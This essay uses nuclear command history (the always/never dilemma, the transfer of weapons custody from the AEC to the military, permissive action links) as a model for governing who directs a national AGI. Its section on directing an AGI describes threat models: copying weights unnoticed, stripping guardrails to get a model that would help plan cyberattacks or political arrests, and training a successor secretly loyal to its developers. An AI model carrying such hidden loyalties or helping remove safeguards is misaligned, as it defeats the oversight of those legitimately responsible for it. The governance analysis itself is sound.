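# The always/never dilemma of nuclear command and control as a model for deciding who can direct a national AGI

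## What is the always/never dilemma, and what would it mean to direct a national AGI?

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the command of nuclear weapons. A government that relies on these weapons to deter an attack needs them to work every time it properly orders their use, even after a surprise strike has killed some of its leaders and wrecked some of its forces. It also needs them never to go off otherwise. Many measures that help meet one of these needs make the other harder to meet. The phrase goes back to the political scientist Peter Feaver, who studied civilian control over the American arsenal in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

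A state that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive work, would have to decide who could direct it and how tightly to restrict them. Nuclear command is an obvious place to look for a model, because governments have spent about eighty years writing special rules for a technology they thought too dangerous for ordinary military command. Who should direct an AGI is a separate question from whether to use AI inside nuclear command systems, for instance to interpret warning data.

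### Two demands and a third

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a US Department of Defense handbook, sets out the rule that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never "in any other environment or for any other reason". The "always" half requires far more than a working bomb. Someone with authority must survive long enough to decide, the order must reach the crews, and the crews must still have weapons to fire. An enemy can prevent this by destroying the weapons on the ground, which strategists call preemption, or by killing the leaders or cutting them off from their forces, which strategists call decapitation.

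*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes one measure that favours "always" and one that favours "never". In advance, leaders can give commanders the ability to fire, which saves time under attack but means fewer people have to approve a weapon's use. Alternatively, they can add layers of approval, which guards against unwanted use but slows the response and gives a decapitating strike a better chance of success. After studying the American accident record, Scott Sagan concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). He thought the organisations had done worse than the public knew at the time but better than anyone should have expected, and he did not blame incompetence.

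Feaver later added a third demand to the pair, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more strictly than conventional ones. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, describes the three demands as a trilemma. A missile force that generals could lawfully fire on their own judgement might be perfectly ready and perfectly safe from accidents, but it would still fail the third demand. In 1958, during a discussion of advance permission to fire nuclear air-defence weapons, President Eisenhower recalled Clausewitz's view that war is a political act and said that civil authorities would therefore seek control. But strict civilian control can make the original dilemma worse, as Feaver and Geers note. If only a few elected people may order a launch, an enemy could prevent one by killing them.

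### Armed bombers in the air

A practice that the US Air Force kept up for about a decade shows the conflict most clearly. Bombers are harder to destroy in a surprise attack when they are in flight than when they are parked on a runway. General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force that operated the long-range bombers, therefore began regular airborne alerts in 1958. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), crews had flown more than 6,000 of these missions by early 1961. At times 12 nuclear-armed bombers were in the air at once, and during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 SAC flew as many as 75 such flights a day. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev noticed the flights and later wrote about them with some respect.

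A change in bomb design made accidents more dangerous. In early weapons the fissile material sat in a separate capsule, which crews usually left out of the bomb. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), in which the Center for Defense Information reprints the Pentagon's accident summaries with comments, describes a bomb that fell through the closed doors of a B-36 near Albuquerque in 1957. Its conventional explosive detonated and left a crater about 25 feet across, but a nuclear explosion was impossible because the capsule was aboard the aircraft and not in the bomb. In the late 1950s the military began to field "sealed-pit" weapons, with the fissile material permanently inside. Crews no longer had to insert a capsule before use, so any safety had to come from switches and circuits.

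Officials disagreed about how safe nuclear weapons were. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a record of a 1958 briefing at which an officer told Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero". But a 1959 study at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the weapons' safety equipment, concluded that absolute safety was impossible as long as the military wanted weapons in a high state of readiness, and that designers had to settle for making accidents unlikely.

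On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Two multi-megaton Mark 39 bombs fell out, both set to "safe". In the first bomb, the break-up pulled out the pins that held back its electrical generator and started the fuzing sequence, one of the steps toward detonation, but the arming switch stopped the process. The second fell without a working parachute, and the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts needed for detonation. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later attributed the escape to two wires that failed to cross. That account is slightly imprecise, since the switch on the first bomb worked as designed. But the National Security Archive also records that the same switch had failed in other incidents.

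At Goldsboro, cords attached to the aircraft pulled the safety pins out as the bombs fell away. Power had complained about these cords in 1959 because he thought another arrangement would work better in operations, and after the crash Sandia's analysts wanted them removed quickly because they were unsafe. A single change could therefore serve both readiness and safety. The dilemma holds for many measures but not all, and some of the conflict in any given year comes from poor design that nobody has fixed yet.

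Airborne alert ended in January 1968, after a B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland. Two years earlier, another B-52 had collided with its tanker above Palomares in Spain. In both accidents, the conventional explosive in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. The Pentagon gave the accidents as one reason for ending the flights, along with cost and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The missiles matter most for the argument because they allowed the United States to give up the risk of the flights without giving up the ability to retaliate. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a "Fact of Life"* (2013) recounts that senior defence officials had wanted to end the flights for years, and that the Thule crash gave them their opportunity. SAC still kept some bombers armed on the ground.

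### Custody, use authority and use control

"Who controls the weapons?" sounds like one question, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

Custody here means physical possession, though the Department of Defense defines it a little more broadly, as responsibility for the control, transfer and movement of weapons and for access to them. Use authority is the legal right to order that weapons be fired, and under Department of Defense policy only the president has it. Use control is the set of devices and procedures that determine whether a person who has a weapon can use it. The definition in the Department of Energy's *Use Control* covers both sides of the dilemma, since it requires these measures to allow timely authorised use "while precluding or delaying" unauthorised detonation. Some safeguards can only delay a detonation long enough for guards to arrive.

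A crew on airborne alert had custody of its bombs but no authority to drop them on its own initiative. Use control was meant to prevent the crew from dropping them anyway. In 1959 it consisted of mechanical and electrical controls in the cockpit and a rule that two men had to act together. Coded locks later made it harder for whoever held a weapon to use it without authorization. Custody mattered more in the 1940s and 1950s, when civilians and officers fought over it, because little else stopped whoever held a complete weapon from using it.

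Feaver calls the two basic arrangements assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep decisions and the means of use at the top, which favours "never". Under delegative control, they pass both down to commanders, which favours "always". Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, treats these as the ends of a spectrum. The 2023 essay adds that every state delegates at some point, because someone in the field has to launch the weapon, and that states differ in when they do it. A delegative state does so in peacetime, while an assertive state waits until late in a crisis. Arceneaux calls the middle position conditional control, where leaders hold weapons closely in peacetime but release them early in a crisis, just as everyone becomes less sure of what is happening. He puts Russia and North Korea in this middle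 group and China in the assertive one. An accurate description of a state's peacetime rules can therefore be a poor guide to who could fire in a crisis.

Domestic politics also affects the choice. Feaver had expected firm civilian control of the military to go with more delegation, presumably because confident civilians are more willing to trust their officers. Arceneaux found the opposite in India and Pakistan. Where the army intervened more in politics, it obtained procedures that let it respond faster. Two countries are too few to establish a general law, but the finding suggests that command arrangements are more than a technical response to an outside threat.

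### Four ways for "never" to fail

The first is accident, which Feaver defined as unintentional launch through sloppy handling, faulty design or some other cause. The Goldsboro accident nearly caused a related disaster, a detonation without a launch. The second is unauthorised use, which is deliberate. A subordinate may defy the chain of command for private reasons, or a field commander may fire because enemy troops are about to overrun the position and there is no time to ask. The third is seizure by an outsider, such as a terrorist group or a foreign army, which Feaver treated as a separate category of "third-party" use. The American safety standards in the Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) make similar distinctions, with separate requirements against inadvertent arming, against deliberate arming without orders, and for physical security.

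No standard in that list covers the remaining failure, a valid order that is a mistake. The president might act on a false warning, be drunk, or judge badly. A weapon that detonates on such an order has worked, by the letter of the official rule. Guards and better switches do not help, and a coded lock still opens because the code is genuine.

Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that an authorised decision must also be legitimate, rational and well informed. Davis, a former senior Pentagon official, observes that most of the effort has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides, and points to Richard Nixon's last days in office, when Nixon was drinking heavily and short of sleep. Time pressure makes an irrational or poorly informed decision more likely. The United States built the ability to launch while under attack, before incoming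 warheads could destroy its forces or kill the president, but launching that quickly leaves very little time to find out whether a warning is real. Winnefeld (2019) therefore proposes an option to delay the response, which would ease some of that pressure. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), goes further and counts "doctrinal" risk, meaning use in line with a state's own declared policy, alongside the risks of accidental and unauthorised use.

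### What directing an AGI involves

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, with no equivalent of a launch button. It does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable computers and gives it work. Directing a national AGI means holding some combination of five powers, and there is no technical reason why the same people should hold all of them.

Holding an AGI's weights is the closest equivalent to having custody of a warhead. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. Unlike a warhead, the file can be copied, and the rightful holders may not notice the theft because the original stays in place.

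Running thousands of copies of the AGI at once takes a lot of chips and electricity. The people who allocate the machines decide how much labour the AGI supplies and to whom. A thief with the weights and a small cluster would have the same model as the state but could run far fewer copies. An agency that owned the data centre but didn't have the weights couldn't run the model at all.

Developers use training to give a model standing rules about whose orders to follow and what to prioritize when they conflict. Operators then give it written instructions for each task, which they can change in minutes. Whoever writes the standing rules may matter more than the official who gives the daily orders, because the rules affect which orders the model obeys.

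Guardrails are the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and the separate filters that block such requests or the answers to them. Someone with access to the system can switch off the filters, and someone with the weights can usually train away the refusals for a small fraction of the original training cost. The resulting guardrail-free model might help plan a cyberattack or the arrest of an opposition party as readily as it would help with routine work. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep such a model, since they need to test what it could do without guardrails. A project should probably assume that it has one.

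The last power is training the successor. The team that chooses the next model's data and goals greatly influences what that model will refuse and whom it will obey, before anyone in government gives it an order. If the current AGI does much of the research, whoever instructs it also influences the next one. A team could also try to train the model to be loyal to the team in a way that ordinary testing would miss.

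Suppose a president has the legal right to set the AGI's tasks, a company holds the weights, the defence ministry owns the data centre, and a research group of thirty people trains the next version. On an organisation chart, the president directs the system. But an engineer at the company who can copy the weights, and who has a friend at the data centre, could still run a copy without guardrails overnight, and the thirty researchers could give the next president a model that obeys the researchers. Use authority over an AGI is the right to give it instructions, and how much control that right provides depends on what stops the people who hold the other powers from going around it.

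## Who held American nuclear weapons, and how did custody pass to the military?

From January 1947 until 1950, a civilian agency held every American nuclear weapon, and the armed forces borrowed them only for short periods of training. By 1967 the armed forces held all the finished weapons. The transfer took more than a dozen separate decisions, most of them small, and several made the next one easier to justify.

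### What Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, and wanted to keep a large say in how atomic energy was managed afterward. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified internal study, a 1945 bill would have let serving officers sit on the governing board for atomic energy and head its staff. Many of the project's scientists opposed the bill, and Congress rejected it.

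The US Congress instead passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which put five civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The president appointed them and the Senate confirmed them. The AEC took ownership of all fissile material, the plants that made it, and every atomic weapon and weapon part. The armed forces got a Military Liaison Committee, which the AEC had to consult and keep informed. If the committee objected to an AEC action, it could complain to the service secretaries, either of whom could take the complaint to the president.

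Civilian custody was the default in American law, but Section 6 let the president order the AEC to hand over any number of weapons to the military whenever he judged that the country's defence required it. He did not need the AEC's agreement or a vote in Congress. Congress left the clause almost unchanged when it revised the Act in 1954.

Nothing in the Act covers the authority to use nuclear weapons, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* in the online archive The President and the Bomb. People often cite the Act as the legal basis for the president's power to order a nuclear strike, but the clause they cite concerns custody.

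### The dispute of 1948

In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, briefed President Truman on the stockpile. The written report left the number of weapons blank, so Lilienthal told him aloud that there were about 13. None was assembled, and no competent team was ready to assemble them. Truman was shocked. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, estimates that launching an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken at least weeks.

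Military leaders thought they could do better if they held the bombs themselves. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces could be ready to use the bombs at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". The next year General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons organisation, added that nobody could rely on a bomb to work unless the soldiers who would use it in battle had already handled, assembled and repaired it. Nichols also wanted a single chain of command from the president down to the unit that would fight. He argued that if two masters controlled one function, people could fail to act out of confusion.

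The AEC first answered on technical grounds. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain, because they needed regular inspection and testing by people skilled enough to notice what could be improved. Lilienthal added that the forces had no experience of handling or storing them. He was right, but they lacked that experience partly because the AEC had custody. Wellerstein notes that officers could not even look at an empty bomb casing without a full FBI investigation, because the casings counted as restricted data.

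The technical argument soon weakened. In May 1948 Donald Carpenter, a businessman who had replaced Brereton, visited the storage sites in New Mexico and watched military technicians train. He concluded that they could do everything custody involved except the surveillance that led to better designs, and he proposed giving the AEC access to the weapons for that purpose. Lilienthal refused, conceding only that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons deployed to military bases overseas. Wellerstein infers from Lilienthal's diaries that he refused partly because he thought the military was far too eager to use the bomb and partly because he wanted to protect his agency's independence.

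The two sides put their cases to Truman on 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the meeting, mostly from Lilienthal's diary, so the account comes from the side that won. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, made four arguments:

- Divided control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack.
- The people who would use the weapon had to know it well.
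- The military could spread the bombs out, ready for prompt delivery if the president approved their use.
- Soldiers' experience with the bombs would help the designers.

Lilienthal repeated that only the AEC had the expertise, but he put more weight on the principle of civilian control, which he said was for Truman to decide.

The military's representatives then damaged their own case. Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, compared the bomb to a product that improves once salesmen take it on the road and hear customers' complaints. Truman replied that it "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the country had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, the Army secretary, objected that spending 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy on weapons made no sense if nobody was going to use them.

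Truman told his cabinet two days later that he had refused the request. His formal letter gave several reasons, including public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, and the state of the world. He may not have meant the refusal to be permanent, since Forrestal understood from Truman that he might reconsider after the autumn election.

Even while the AEC had full legal custody, soldiers did most of the work. At Site Baker, one of the national storage sites, the AEC had 11 people in 1950 and the military had about 500, roughly 200 of them guards. Military technicians inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision, and the AEC had no plan to do this without them. The 11 civilians could not have stopped the garrison from taking the bombs, but they could refuse to release them and could tell Washington if anyone tried to take them.

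### Casings first, then cores

Early bombs could be stored in two parts. The casing, with its conventional explosives, was large and heavy, but the nuclear capsule, or core, was small enough to store separately and fly in at short notice. Truman could therefore compromise by letting the military hold the casings while the AEC kept the capsules. In wartime, crews would collect the capsules and insert them after take-off. A state could similarly give one agency an AGI's weights and another the computers, if it could accept the delay in bringing them together.

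In June 1950 Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 sets of non-nuclear parts for training. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also wanted casings near the likely targets to shorten preparations for an attack and save scarce transport aircraft. The chairman of the Military Liaison Committee persuaded the AEC's commissioners, and the AEC and the Pentagon took the proposal to Truman together. Norris, Arkin and Burr, who studied the declassified history, put the first shipment to Britain at 89 sets. Truman then approved more sets for Guam and 15 for an aircraft carrier.

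The exact date of the British decision is uncertain. The Pentagon's history gives 11 June 1950, but this is probably a mistake, because the same history attributes the decision to the Korean War, which began on 25 June. The account the AEC wrote for the Kennedy White House in 1961, which a staff member forwarded in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, puts the transfer in August.

Separate storage also made accidents less dangerous. On 5 August 1950 a B-29 carrying one of the casings to Guam crashed just after take-off in California. As firefighters worked on the burning aircraft, nearly 5,000 pounds of conventional explosive went off. The accident killed 19 people, but the capsule was not aboard.

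Truman first released nuclear cores on 6 April 1951, during a Chinese offensive in Korea. According to Norris and colleagues, nine cores reached Guam in late June, giving the military its first complete weapons. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, took custody as the president's personal representative. Truman had not consulted the AEC. Gordon Dean, by then its chairman, learned of the Joint Chiefs' request and called the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time they met. Dean thought this ended the AEC's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve, though he left with the impression that Truman would consult the AEC before using the bombs.

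Wellerstein's 2025 book offers a political explanation. According to the summary in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman was preparing to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, and wanted to show that he still supported the military. In return, the military would accept civilian control. Wellerstein calls the agreement unspoken, so probably no document proves it. The small number of weapons is consistent with a political gesture, although nine atomic bombs in the western Pacific also had an obvious military use.

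The Joint Chiefs asked for a more general arrangement in December 1951, and Truman approved one on 10 September 1952. The Department of Defense would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States. Within the country, it would hold as many as were necessary for "operational flexibility and military readiness", and the AEC would keep the rest. The president would still decide on any use and have to order each transfer. But the argument was now about how many weapons readiness required, which the armed forces were in the best position to judge. Pentagon officials also considered asking for the whole stockpile, but dropped the idea after consulting the State Department and the AEC.

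By 1953 the military had a large number of casings overseas and very few cores. The defence secretary, with the agreement of the secretary of state and the AEC chairman, asked President Eisenhower for enough cores to match. Eisenhower approved this on 20 June for ships and for bases where the United States needed no other government's permission. According to the AEC's account, the casings would be no use unless cores were readily available. The cautious decision in 1950 to transfer only casings had therefore become an argument for transferring cores too. The transfer provided cores for about half of the casings in military hands.

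### Eisenhower's compromise over the largest bombs

By October 1954 the Pentagon had asked for enough weapons to give it control of nearly half the stockpile. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, suggested to Eisenhower that the AEC could keep custody even of weapons at military bases. But the commission agreed with the defence secretary that custody should pass to the military, and Eisenhower approved a programme to spread weapons across bases at home and abroad.

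The AEC resisted more strongly over thermonuclear weapons. In August 1955 Eisenhower ruled that the AEC would keep custody of every weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, even those at military bases and on ships. The AEC posted small detachments to look after them. No one could insert a capsule into one of these bombs unless the AEC's custodian approved and was present.

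This was the most serious American attempt to keep a civilian beside a weapon that the military was ready to use, and it ran into trouble almost immediately. In the large bombs of the time, crews had to fit the capsule into its insertion mechanism before they loaded the bomb onto an aircraft. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, told Strauss in April 1956 that if a base commander had warning of an attack and sent his bombers away to save them, they would leave with incomplete bombs and have to land again before they could strike. Wilson also complained that a civilian custodian aboard a warship, whatever his cover story, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

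In June 1956 the AEC agreed to withdraw its civilians from ships, aircraft and other transport, and let selected officers act as its custodians there. Eisenhower extended this to all the dispersed weapons in February 1957. The commander of a bomber base now held the bombs for the AEC and also commanded the crews that would drop them. Wilson may well have been right when he argued that officers would obey the AEC's rules as faithfully as civilians did, but the arrangement no longer required the consent of anyone outside the military.

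Eisenhower also loosened the AEC's control of the weapons in its own storage sites. A practice alert in June 1955 had revealed serious delays in the procedure for releasing them in an emergency. In April 1956 he approved a new procedure that let certain senior commanders declare a defence emergency, after which the AEC's custodians would hand over every finished weapon. The custodians would get the message through military channels, and nobody had to ask the president first. A revision in 1960 moved this power from individual commanders to the Joint Chiefs or higher authority.

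In February 1959, with the AEC's agreement, Eisenhower transferred all dispersed weapons to the military, whatever their yield. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard about the plan beforehand. This left the military with about 82 per cent of the stockpile.

The last transfer caused hardly any argument. By 1966 the AEC held about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6 per cent of the total, at eight military storage sites. Glenn Seaborg, its chairman, proposed giving them up because the AEC no longer saw any practical reason to keep them. The change would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

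### A much larger arsenal

According to Wellerstein, when Eisenhower took office in 1953 the United States had around 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the AEC held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961 it had some 18,000, with about 90 per cent under military control. This is consistent with the AEC's 1961 account, in which it put its own share at less than 10 per cent.

The AEC's share fell mainly because the military received most of the new weapons. Ten per cent of 18,000 is 1,800, so the AEC may well have held more weapons in 1961 than in 1953. Growth was fastest at the end. According to the Pentagon's history, there were 2,280 weapons in mid-1955 and 12,305 four years later. Civilian custody was already awkward for a few hundred large bombs, and it would have needed many more people to cover thousands of weapons around the world.

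### Did the technology force the change?

Wellerstein gives three connected causes. First, presidents put more value on being able to use nuclear weapons quickly as the Cold War grew more dangerous and the Soviet Union acquired the bomb. Second, the AEC fought less hard for custody after Lilienthal, who had believed that a new agency's early habits would settle its later powers. Third, the weapons became easier for soldiers to maintain and more closely tied to particular aircraft and missiles, and sealed-pit weapons had no separate capsule that civilians could hold back.

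Wellerstein warns against overstating the third cause. He argues that the designs could have allowed for civilian custody if that had been the main concern. The timing supports him. Sealed weapons arrived in the late 1950s. By then Truman had given the military its first cores and agreed to the 1952 formula, and Eisenhower had approved the wide dispersal of complete bombs. Sealed weapons therefore helped to finish the transfer of custody but cannot have started it.

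Designers could also keep a removable core when officials wanted one. Norris and colleagues found that the AEC kept making some bombs with separate capsules for quite some time after sealed designs appeared. They think this was politically useful because the United States could store casings without cores in countries like France and Japan, where complete nuclear weapons were a sensitive issue.

A sealed weapon could have other removable parts. In 1969 the National Guard ran more than half of the active air-defence missile sites in the continental United States. Its members were not Defense Department employees and could not legally have custody of the nuclear warheads. The government therefore stationed a custodial detachment at each site to control access to the plug that armed the warhead. In principle, an AEC official could have guarded such a plug as easily as a capsule.

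Wellerstein's argument is less convincing for long-range missiles. By the 1960s the time available for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes. Having a civilian fit a plug in each missile silo would have used up some of those minutes, and on a submarine the civilian would have had to live aboard. The Pentagon's history concludes that AEC custody of these weapons would have seriously weakened the deterrent. That history comes from the department that won the dispute, but it is probably right on this point. Still, building a force that could fire within minutes was a strategic choice, and the AEC's laboratories helped to build it.

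Some members of Congress noticed the pattern as it was happening. In 1960, during a dispute over American weapons on allied aircraft, Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, complained of an "erosion of civilian control". He blamed steady military pressure, a series of small concessions, and the number and variety of weapons. By its own account, the AEC had made no concerted effort to defend civilian control since the spring of 1956.

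### What civilian custody achieved

Civilian custody did not limit the size of the arsenal. The AEC both made and stored the bombs, and the stockpile grew from about 13 to about 1,000 while the AEC held nearly all of it. In 1949 Lilienthal saw no evidence that the country needed the large increase in production that the military wanted. Then the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and the pressure for more weapons became overwhelming. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the AEC's official history, describes an "inexorable shift" in the agency's aims, from hopes for peaceful atomic energy to the needs of national security.

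The better argument for civilian custody is that it made early use less likely. Wellerstein suspects that if Truman and Lilienthal had treated the bomb like any other weapon, the results in Europe or Asia could have been disastrous. Wellerstein's 2025 book develops this into a larger argument that Truman gathered power over nuclear weapons into the presidency "to make sure they were not used again" (quoted in Lauder, *The Burden of the Bomb*).

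It is hard to separate the effect of custody from the effect of Truman's own reluctance. If the only person who could order an attack did not want one, it may not have mattered much who kept the cores. But it was not always clear who could give the order. Royall pointed out in May 1948 that the government had no settled policy, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might authorise the use of atomic bombs themselves. The National Security Council did not put the president's sole authority in writing until that September, in NSC-30. Until then, the AEC's custody was a practical obstacle to any commander who thought he could order an attack himself. The condition of the bombs was another obstacle, because nobody could have used them quickly.

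After September 1948 custody was mainly a safeguard against disobedience. Lilienthal had good reason to think that many officers were keen to use the bomb, but that didn't mean they would use it without an order. The AEC was also a weak check on the president, as Dean discovered in 1951. The strongest effect of AEC custody was probably to slow the military down. An officer who wanted the weapons ready for use had to persuade a second agency or go to the president, which gave Truman the chance to refuse, as he did in 1948.

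By 1959 most American nuclear weapons were held by people who had no general authority to use them, though Eisenhower had given some commanders advance permission to do so in certain emergencies. Only military discipline and the use controls of the time could prevent a crew from carrying out an unauthorised attack.

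## How does a permissive action link separate holding a weapon from being able to use it?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. By 1960 the American armed forces held most of the country's nuclear weapons and had put some on allies' aircraft and missiles. Worries about those weapons in Europe led to the PAL.

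### What Congress found in Europe

In late 1960 five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries. At airfields in Germany and Turkey they saw aircraft on alert, loaded with working American bombs, with a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The details are uncertain, but the visitors apparently asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off. When he said he would shoot the pilot, Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

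American law required the United States to keep possession of these weapons, which it did on paper. In a February 1961 letter to President Kennedy, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned of unauthorised use under a "fictional weapons custody system". Chet Holifield, who had led the tour, told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the arrangement was "just a token custody" and that he had worried about unstable governments, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt". Such worries were realistic. In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) cites a French nuclear test in Algeria that was really a way to destroy a bomb before rebel generals could seize it.

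Britain's Thor missiles had a stronger safeguard. Under a "two-key" system, a launch needed an American officer's key as well as a British one. James Ramey still objected in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, because defence officials had told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1958 that American warheads would stay separate from the aircraft or missiles that carried them. The Thor system joined an American warhead to a British missile, which Ramey thought gave the United States joint custody at most. An ally willing to use force could also take the American officer's key.

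### Kennedy's order of June 1962

During the tour Agnew suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control. The weapons laboratories soon had working hardware, and in May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, sent him a review of what such a lock could do. Wiesner listed four possible purposes, in rising order of difficulty:

- stopping a single mentally ill person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
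- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle
- making weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them

Wiesner thought existing measures already partly achieved the first goal. The available locks could not fully achieve the last goal, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. But he expected the locks to deter soldiers from using their weapons without permission.

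He also gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The broadest, at $23.4 million, covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces, with installation finished by August 1964. Kennedy chose the broadest on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The order did not apply to long-range missiles in the United States.

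It went further than the committee wanted. Holifield accepted locks on weapons in allied hands but saw no need for them on American ships, where they might cause delay. The administration also wanted to treat all the NATO countries alike, but Holifield preferred to judge each one separately because he trusted some governments much more than others.

Installation was slow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without Kennedy's permission. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project top priority the following March. Yet in 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, presumably Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, the defence secretary learned that many of the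 smaller battlefield weapons still lacked PALs. Fitting the rest took another two years.

### How the lock works

The prototype that the laboratories proposed in 1961 had two parts, joined by a cable. The operator entered a code through a connector near the weapon's surface, and a small decoder deep inside controlled a switch in the arming circuits. The switch stayed open, and the weapon could not arm, until the decoder received the right code. The code only closed the switch, so the crew still had to arm and release the weapon in the usual way.

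The depth of the lock matters because a thief who can't find the code may try to go around the lock. Designers simply attached the earliest PALs to the weapon's circuitry, and soon realised that someone could wire around them. They placed later ones deep enough that an intruder would have to take the weapon apart to reach them. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, the second American weapons design laboratory, began designing a weapon that would disable itself if anyone interfered with the PAL, so the lock itself would not have to be indestructible. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. Some later weapons also have a protective skin, and breaking through it ruins the weapon.

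Stein and Feaver (1987) reported in *Assuring control of nuclear weapons* that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was thought unable to detonate one of these later weapons without the code. One weapons designer compared the task to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because the details are secret. Admiral Gerald Miller made a more modest claim to Congress in 1976, describing PALs as devices that reduce the probability of an unauthorised detonation.

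A limit on wrong guesses keeps someone from finding the code by trying every value. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so someone who could try one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. If the lock allowed only ten tries, the chance of success would fall to one in 1,000, and a six-digit code would reduce it to one in 100,000. In later PALs, too many wrong codes disable the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. This makes theft less useful, but a crew with a garbled code could also lose a working weapon in the middle of a war.

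American PALs fall into five lettered categories, which followed simpler combination locks. Public descriptions differ on some details.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Three digits at first | Blocked a circuit or covered a part needed for arming; later versions let two people hold half the combination each |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews entered the code with a portable device |
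| Category B | Four digits | Used on bombs; could be operated from some cockpits, and let staff relock the weapon or change its code |
| Category C | Six digits | Limited the number of wrong codes, as some late category B locks did |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepted different codes for unlocking, training and disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Added electronics based on cryptography and stronger protection against tampering |

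Wiesner had recommended the mechanical locks as a stopgap for weapons that could not easily take anything better, but about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had them in 1981.

Less is known about the encrypted locks. Donald Cotter, a former senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, confirmed in 1987 that the newer circuits used methods from cryptography. A common guess is that the code unscrambles data the weapon needs in order to detonate properly. This would be much more secure than a switch, which a thief might be able to find and close, because a thief who found the scrambled data would still need the code. No public evidence confirms this guess, and some features in the table suggest a more complicated design.

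### Protection against accidents

PALs are easy to confuse with the devices that prevent accidental detonation, partly because both can interrupt the same circuits. Modern American weapons enclose the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A strong link is a tough switch that normally stops current from passing through the barrier. It lets current through only when it receives a pattern of signals that a fire, a crash or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part needed for detonation that is designed to fail early. A typical example is a capacitor that stops working in a fire. A fire severe enough to damage the strong link should already have ruined the weak one.

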